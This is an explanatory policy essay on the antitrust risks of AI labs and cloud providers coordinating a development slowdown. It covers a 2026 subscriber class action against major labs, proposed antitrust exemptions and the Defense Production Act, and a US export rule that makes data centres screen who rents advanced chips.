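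If every frontier lab joined a pause, providers would have little need to withhold capacity, since none of the labs would want more chips for research. Withholding would serve only to punish labs that stayed out. The Supreme Court condemned this kind of private enforcement in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), in which dress designers refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. One of its objections was that the guild had set itself up as a private government for the industry.

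### The lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown

American courts may soon have to decide whether AI labs made an illegal agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI unit) in federal court in Northern California. They claim the companies agreed to slow development and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

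The lawsuit described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) alleges that the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay calling for slower development. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

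The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. They also don't object to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their argument closely follows *Professional Engineers*. In the complaint, they say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

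The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives did more than endorse an essay. Public support for slowing down doesn't commit anyone to a date, a limit or a penalty. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that it was acting alone, and the plaintiffs as evidence that the plan was already under way.

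The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let it separate. There is no known ruling on whether the companies broke the law.

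If providers answered a lab's public call by promising one after another to refuse its rivals, they would risk a similar lawsuit. The rivals could probably prove their losses more easily than subscribers can, because they could point to specific machines that the providers had refused to rent them.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Smaller AI companies worry that a joint slowdown would protect the leaders from competition. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a private slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few labs with the most computing, money and customers. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, says its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that a freeze would let whoever has the best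 model today dominate.

Bellamy's argument depends on everyone stopping at once. If only labs above a certain level of capability stopped, his institute could keep working and catch up. Amodei asked the government for something narrower than a freeze, a waiver covering certain safety conversations between labs.

Officials remain suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. His argument works well for labs that want to share test results or warn each other about attacks, but it doesn't help much with an agreement to stop developing models or to refuse customers.

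The objection is stronger against coordinated withholding, because smaller labs rent most of their computing. A rule covering only very large training clusters would spare those labs most of the harm.

### A law that requires providers to refuse

The safest route is a law that requires providers to withhold capacity. Felstead points out that labs obeying a legal duty to stop wouldn't be conspiring, and the same should hold for providers obeying a duty to refuse. A law could bar any provider from renting more than a set amount of capacity to a developer without approved safeguards. It could also cover small providers that would never join a voluntary agreement, and apply the same limit to labs that own their data centres.

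Providers could do much of the checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for them: protecting AI systems from theft and attack, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against customers who break the rules. The paper argues that providers already have most of the information they need to estimate how much computing a job uses and whether it is a large training run or inference, and that they wouldn't need to read the customer's code or data.

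That would be enough to enforce a limit on large training runs. But each provider sees only its own machines, so a regulator would have to combine records from several providers to catch a lab that split its work among them.

Congress seems unlikely to pass such a law soon. Providers may still lobby for one together, because American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government.

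### Exemptions and government approval

Congress could instead exempt certain agreements from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it lets ventures that notify the government limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict how participants market, distribute or provide a product or service. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. Providers would need an exception that also covered joint refusals to rent out computing capacity.

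Felstead also discusses a draft bill by the Law Reform Institute that would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. The wording comes from a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. The bill might let providers warn each other about a dangerous customer, but an agreement to turn that customer away is hard to describe as assistance.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Some senators had already tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Critics include Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

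Without a new law, providers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They would describe their plan, and the department would say that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". But even after a favourable letter, the department could change its mind, and state attorneys general and rival labs could still sue.

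Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. With the president's approval, companies can make voluntary agreements that support national defence, and the section gives them a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out those agreements. The government must first find that conditions may threaten national defence, and the attorney general must conclude that no less restrictive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

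Providers could argue that AI agents breaking into computer systems are a comparable threat, since the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. They would have to stay within the agreed plan to keep their legal protection, which wouldn't apply under European law. The larger obstacle is that President Trump is unlikely to approve an agreement based on the danger of AI taking over the world, since he has called that idea a "HOAX".

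### How the government already makes providers screen customers

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. These companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they had appeared free to rent them in countries such as Malaysia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS now claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised much of the industry.

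The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". ChinaTalk equates that limit with about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a tiny fraction of a frontier lab's capacity. Linked data centres that share work count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between sites.

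The screening works through the supply of chips:

1. The supplier asks the data centre about its customers, including who owns them and whether they are renting on someone else's behalf.
2. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.
3. If no licence is needed, the supplier must warn the data centre that it will need one if it later starts serving restricted customers above the limit.
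4. Some data centres that already serve such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS decides case by case.

Pressure on providers had an effect even before the rule. ChinaTalk reports that in early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with the developer Moonshot, who said that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

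ChinaTalk's model suggests a smaller effect if enforcement is patchy. Each additional 10 percent of China's rented computing that the rule stops puts China's supply of frontier computing (clusters of more than 2,000 chips) a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028.

The rule has several gaps. It doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing capacity in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show people. Read broadly, that exemption could cover much other work. Intermediaries can also hide the real customer, and American prosecutors are already investigating Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

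A court might also narrow the rule. BIS had advised that renting out computing power wasn't subject to its export rules, and had supported a bill to expand its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's powers.

A rule to protect a safety pause could use many of the same mechanisms, and it might be easier to enforce, because only a handful of labs can use a frontier training cluster. But it would have to cover American data centres, where most of the released capacity would probably be. It would also need a different test for whom to restrict. BIS can restrict a customer because of where its parent company is based, but under a pause rule, regulators would have to identify the labs whose work was too dangerous to continue, or else restrict every lab.

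The November rule also lets data centres rent the same chips to anyone it doesn't restrict. If American labs rent the capacity that Asian data centres are now offering to US buyers, the rule will have slowed Chinese labs partly by freeing computing capacity for their competitors.
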